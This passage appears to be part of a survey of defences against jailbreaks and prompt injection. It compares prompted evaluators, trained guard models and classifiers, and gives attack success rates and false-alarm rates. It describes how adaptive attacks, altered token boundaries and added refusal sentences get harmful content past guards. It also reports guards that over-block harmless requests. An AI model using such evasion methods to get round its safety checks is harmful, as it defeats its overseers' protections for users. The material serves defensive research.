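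The theorem shows that such models exist by constructing one, which may behave in contrived ways. It does not show that ordinary chat models are like this, and it does not apply to an evaluator as slow and capable as the model it protects. A developer can therefore use the answering model itself as the evaluator, as DATDP did successfully with both Claude and Llama-3-8B. The evaluator then understands more with every upgrade, but the developer can no longer leave it unchanged and has to retest its wording each time.

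### The cost of repetition

Prices have fallen far enough that the cost of five or 25 extra calls per request is often a minor problem. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, checking each of 1,000 requests once cost about $0.06 with gpt-oss-120b and $0.49 with GPT-5.2. Checking each request five times would cost about $0.32 and $2.46 respectively. DATDP would cost more because its evaluator writes out its reasoning, while these evaluators output only a single digit.

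The delay may matter more to users. A single check took 0.72 seconds with gpt-oss-120b and 1.04 seconds with GPT-5.2. Running all the checks at once keeps the delay close to that of one check. Running them in sequence is slower but lets the system stop as soon as the result is certain. With 25 runs, nine "yes" verdicts are enough to block a request and 17 "no" verdicts to pass it, so an obviously harmless request needs about a third fewer calls.

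A developer could also repeat an evaluation only where repetition helps. If the evaluator nearly always gives the same verdict, one run is almost as good as five, and the money would be better spent on a second evaluator that makes different mistakes.

### The case for fitting defences to the model

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about reuse. The paper tests defences against requests that use ordinary persuasion, such as appeals to emotion or authority. One defence was a system prompt describing the model as "not easily persuaded". Another was a separate model, fine-tuned to reduce each request to its core before the answering model received it. The table shows attack success rates and GPT-4's score out of ten on a test of general usefulness.

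| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| System prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Fine-tuned summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The system prompt hardly affected usefulness, but it worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. The summariser stopped nearly every attack on all three models but made them much less useful. Zeng and colleagues therefore argue that developers should choose a defence to suit the model and the threat instead of using one for everything.

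Their results also support part of the case for reuse. The defence with the most consistent effect was the separate component, which did not depend on how the answering model responded to a safety prompt. Choosing between two existing defences for each model also takes far less work than designing a new one. The main difficulty is that a defence can block attacks just as well on a new model but make that model unacceptably less useful for ordinary requests, so a developer has to measure both effects.

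### Attackers who adapt

The most serious objection is that researchers often test defences only against fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, using automated search and a competition with over 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

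Simple prompts did badly against adaptive attacks. One marks the text to trust, and another repeats the user's task after the untrusted material. These two had held one set of fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both over 95% of the time. Attacks succeeded against the optimised suffix of Zhou and colleagues 96% to 98% of the time. Separate detectors did little better, with attacks succeeding over 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. None of the 12 defences is known to work by having a general model judge each request several times, so these results do not show how well DATDP would do, but they give little reason for optimism.

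Complicated defences failed as well. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against three models trained to resist attacks. The results are evidence against relying on any of these defences alone, and they do not favour the more elaborate ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, and they ask researchers to publish simple defences that people can examine and try to break.

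If every defence eventually needs replacing, one that is easy to replace has an advantage. The US standards agency NIST describes a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt, and concludes that organisations have to keep monitoring and updating their defences. A developer can change an evaluator's instructions in an afternoon. But reuse also helps attackers. If many products rely on the same public evaluator, an attacker can find a prompt that works on a private copy and then use it against all of them.

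Some reusable defences do not depend on a model's judgement. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates adaptive prompt injections for AI agents, tested defences on five models and found that fixed tests often greatly overestimate them. Of five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, only Progent remained effective against the adaptive ones. Progent restricts which tools an agent may use and how, and ordinary software enforces those limits. In the customer-service example, the company could set up its software so that the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's account. That rule would still apply after any change of model, whatever an attacker got the model to attempt.

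## Trained guard models as reusable defences

A guard model is trained to do the same job as a prompted evaluator, usually by fine-tuning a general model on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Like an evaluator, it can stay in place when a developer replaces the main model. Its verdicts depend on its design and training.

### Position and training

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, classifies them partly by when they act. A guard can check the request before it reaches the main model, check the answer before it reaches the user, or work while the main model is generating the answer. If the guard detects a problem, the user gets a fixed refusal.

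OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to train a safety classifier. People collect and label thousands of examples according to a safety policy, and the classifier infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. Because it never receives the policy itself, every change of policy requires retraining.

A guard of this kind can stay in use after the model it protects is replaced, because it receives only text from that model and needs no access to its weights, hidden states or chat template. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two guard systems that protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. They judged that the difference in models mattered little, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That supports reuse, but they did not keep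 the guard fixed and change only the model. Wang, Ji and colleagues, however, complain that many guardrails do not adapt easily to other models or kinds of attack.

### Guards that read a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. It takes a written policy and the content to judge as input, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the same day without retraining the model.

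In the main test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right for every policy. The two versions of the guard model scored 46.3% and 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general models they were made from, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). GPT-5 Thinking, a much stronger general model, scored 43.2%. Training a model to apply policies evidently helped, but the guard models had no advantage over GPT-5 Thinking on ToxicChat, a public set of real user requests.

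OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computation. To limit the delay and computation, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and has the reasoning model check only what they select.

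The model may also be easier to manipulate than the one it came from. In tests of conflicting instructions, the larger version resisted one kind of prompt injection 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the original model. For the smaller version, the figures were 51.2% and 63.9%. These tests measured chat, a use OpenAI advises against, rather than classification. But a guard constantly reads text written by attackers, so a developer should test it on content that contains instructions.

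### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues found that the system remained vulnerable to attacks that looked harmful only when the request and answer were read together.

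The version they published in January 2026, Constitutional Classifiers++, therefore judges each answer in the context of its request. It also works in two stages to save computation. A simple classifier called a linear probe checks every exchange, using hidden states that the protected model has already calculated:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ contains the hidden states from all layers, W and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

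final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Normal traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
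| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large, but the gain in security is less certain. Professional attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in 198,000 on the newest system, but a result at least this favourable to the newest system would occur about 15% of the time if the two were equally secure. Outside the official test, experts also found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against the two-stage system without a probe.

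The probe depends on the protected model, a dependence that a separate guard was meant to avoid. Like OmniGuard's classifier, it reads the model's hidden states, so Anthropic has to train another probe for each new model. The classifier made from Haiku reads only text, so Anthropic could keep it. Retraining the probe is fairly easy, since a quarter of the existing examples was enough in Anthropic's experiments.

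### Security, cost and usefulness

Wang, Ji and colleagues argue that researchers too often report only how many attacks a guardrail stops. They propose also measuring the delay and memory use it adds and the share of harmless requests it blocks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, took such measurements for guards that check requests to Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over six kinds of jailbreak.

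| Guard | Attacks let through | Attack success | Delay | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.98% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 9.20% | 0.71 s | 22.2 GB |
| WildGuard | 39.02% | 6.25% | 4.77 s | 22.7 GB |
| GuardReasoner | 24.13% | 4.48% | 11.90 s | 15.3 GB |

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before each verdict. It let through the fewest attacks of the three but took almost 12 seconds, while the main model answered in less than one second. Another guardrail, QGuard, stopped every attack but also blocked nearly every harmless request.

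The results also show that a guard can block many attacks without preventing much harm. Without a guard, one automated attack succeeded in 13% of attempts. Llama Guard blocked 62% of the attempts but lowered the success rate only to 10%, because most of the attempts it blocked would have failed anyway. It let through about three quarters of those that would have succeeded. A developer choosing a guard for a new model should therefore test it on attacks that succeed against that model.

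### New prompts and unfamiliar templates

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tests ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Part of the drop comes from the different mix of prompts. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, while about 500 of the published ones appear to be harmless chat messages. A guard that lets almost everything through scores well on harmless messages, so its accuracy would fall on the new set even if it detected harm equally well in both sets. The last column of the table gives an estimate of this effect, based on each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts.

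| Guard | Published prompts | New prompts | Drop in points | Drop expected from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

The mix explains nearly all the drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B and almost none of it for Qwen3Guard-8B. Qwen3Guard's makers may have trained it on the published prompts or on very similar ones. The new prompts may also be harder, because many present a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. Some labels are debatable too. In one prompt, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's supplier database, which could be a genuine question.

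Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, but it was right only about half the time on the new prompts. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6%. A developer's software should treat such responses, like empty ones, as failed checks.

A guard's accuracy also depends on the template used to present content to it. The same study tested five guards with seven templates, six from different guard families and one minimal version. Accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B, from 85.8% to 86.8%, but by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B, from 48.6% with the minimal template to 69.3% with the best one. ShieldGemma's own template gave 63.2%, so a guard's own template is not always the best choice.

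In the study, Qwen3Guard-8B had the most stable accuracy across templates but the largest drop on new prompts. This contradicts the study's suggestion that stability across templates may indicate how well a guard copes with new attacks, so a developer needs to test both.

### Altered token boundaries

A guard model has its own tokeniser, which may split the words of a harmful request into unfamiliar pieces. The guard may then miss the harm, even if the main model can still interpret the request.

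SelfGrader is one response to weaknesses of this kind. It uses a prompted model, not a trained guard, and asks it to grade each request from 0 to 100. Instead of waiting for a written verdict, it takes the probability of each number as the model's first output token and calculates the average grade:

grade = Σ v · p(v)

where v is a number from 0 to 100 and p(v) is its probability. SelfGrader does this once for how malicious the request is (M) and once for how harmless it is (B), then calculates

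score = ½M + ½(100 − B)

and blocks the request if the score is above 50. For example, a request with M = 80 and B = 30 gets a score of 75. The prompt contains worked examples that show the model what the grades mean.

On the six kinds of jailbreak in the earlier comparison, SelfGrader let through 2.51% of attacks, and 0.11% succeeded. It blocked 1.91% of harmless requests and took 0.77 seconds. It let through 70.27% of attacks when the worked examples were removed, and blocked 29.26% of harmless requests when the grade for harmlessness was removed.

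Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested an attack that alters token boundaries. SelfGrader let through 2.18% of these requests, compared with 90.48% for Llama Guard and 43.06% for SelfDefend, another prompted method. But SelfDefend had let through 43.69% of the other attacks, so the altered boundaries seem to have made no difference to it. Only Llama Guard did clearly worse than on the other attacks. SelfGrader is evidently a strong detector, but the comparison does not show that its way of reading the verdict solves the tokeniser problem, and the request itself still passes through an ordinary tokeniser.

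The method also depends on the tokeniser, because each number on the scale has to be a single token. If a new model's tokeniser splits 57 into 5 and 7, the developer has to use a shorter scale. With a scale of two numbers, SelfGrader let through 11.07% of attacks.

By default, SelfGrader uses the protected model to grade requests sent to that model. This design needed only 0.6 GB of extra memory, but every upgrade to the model also replaces the guard.

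### Shortcuts learned from training data

A guard could also learn from its training data that any answer containing a refusal is safe, even if the rest of it is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful requests in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contained a refusal, and all of those were labelled "unharmful". In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful".

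To test this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to harmful answers and changed nothing else. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they added three sentences that were not refusals, such as a statement about the capital of France. The table gives the results for the five guards whose training data they knew.

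| Guard | Training data | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

Aegis2 contains a wider variety of safe answers, including explanations of harm and offers of other help. The two guards trained on it reacted barely more to refusals than to the control sentences. This is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways. The weakness also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is unpublished, and was generally worse in smaller versions.

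Feng, Zang and colleagues then looked for the parts of each guard responsible for the shortcut and switched them off. They used 300 examples per guard and switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the attention heads and neurons. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The repair also worked on other data and when the refusal came later in the answer. However, each guard needs its own repair, so a developer who moves to a different guard has to repeat the process.

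This shortcut could make a guard less effective when developers upgrade the main model. Suppose the old model either refused a request or helped with it, while the new one often declines part of a request and answers the rest. A guard that treats any refusal as a sign of safety could miss harmful answers more often, even though its weights haven't changed. No one has measured this on successive models, but a developer can check by running the existing guard on a sample of the new model's answers.

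Guards against prompt injection have the opposite problem and block harmless text that resembles an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these guards on 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then retested them on the 113 prompts with those words removed.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts blocked | Blocked with attack words | Blocked after removal |
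|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because they use the same prompts with and without the words. The words account for 30 points of ProtectAIv2's false alarms but only 11 of LakeraGuard's, so something else about these prompts must also have triggered LakeraGuard. FMOPS and Deepset block most ordinary prompts anyway, so they would be unusable in most products.

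A customer who writes "ignore my previous message, I found the order number" could easily set off such a guard. Replacing the main model would not help, because the guard would still react to the same words.

Li, Yu and colleagues found a similar fault in Llama 3 and Mistral models that researchers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. When the input contained two harmless questions, one of these models refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. It had apparently learned to associate attacks with text late in the input. Building the defence into the main model therefore does not prevent such shortcuts.

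### Whether the exchange is worthwhile

A guard's faults are easier to track than a safety prompt's. An open guard's weights, tokeniser and template stay the same until the developer running it changes them, so most test results remain valid after the main model changes. The exception is results for checking the main model's answers, because the new model may phrase them differently. A text-only guard, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, also cannot check pictures or speech.

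Providers keep adjusting their guards. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. A month later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A separate guard can stay in use for a long time, but its makers may have to revise what it blocks even while the main model stays the same.

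Anthropic also has the main model check its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses for it to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers expect self-assessment to improve with each new model, unlike a fixed guard. But a user who has manipulated the model may also have influenced its assessment, so there is good reason to pair it with a separate guard, as Anthropic does.

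A guard's written policy and labelled examples are the parts most likely to remain usable through many upgrades, since neither depends on a particular tokeniser or set of weights. Anthropic moved its classifiers from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 by training the newer model with the same standard procedure. But reusing examples also preserves their gaps. WildGuardMix contains no refusals labelled harmful, so a new guard trained on it would have no such examples, however capable its base model.
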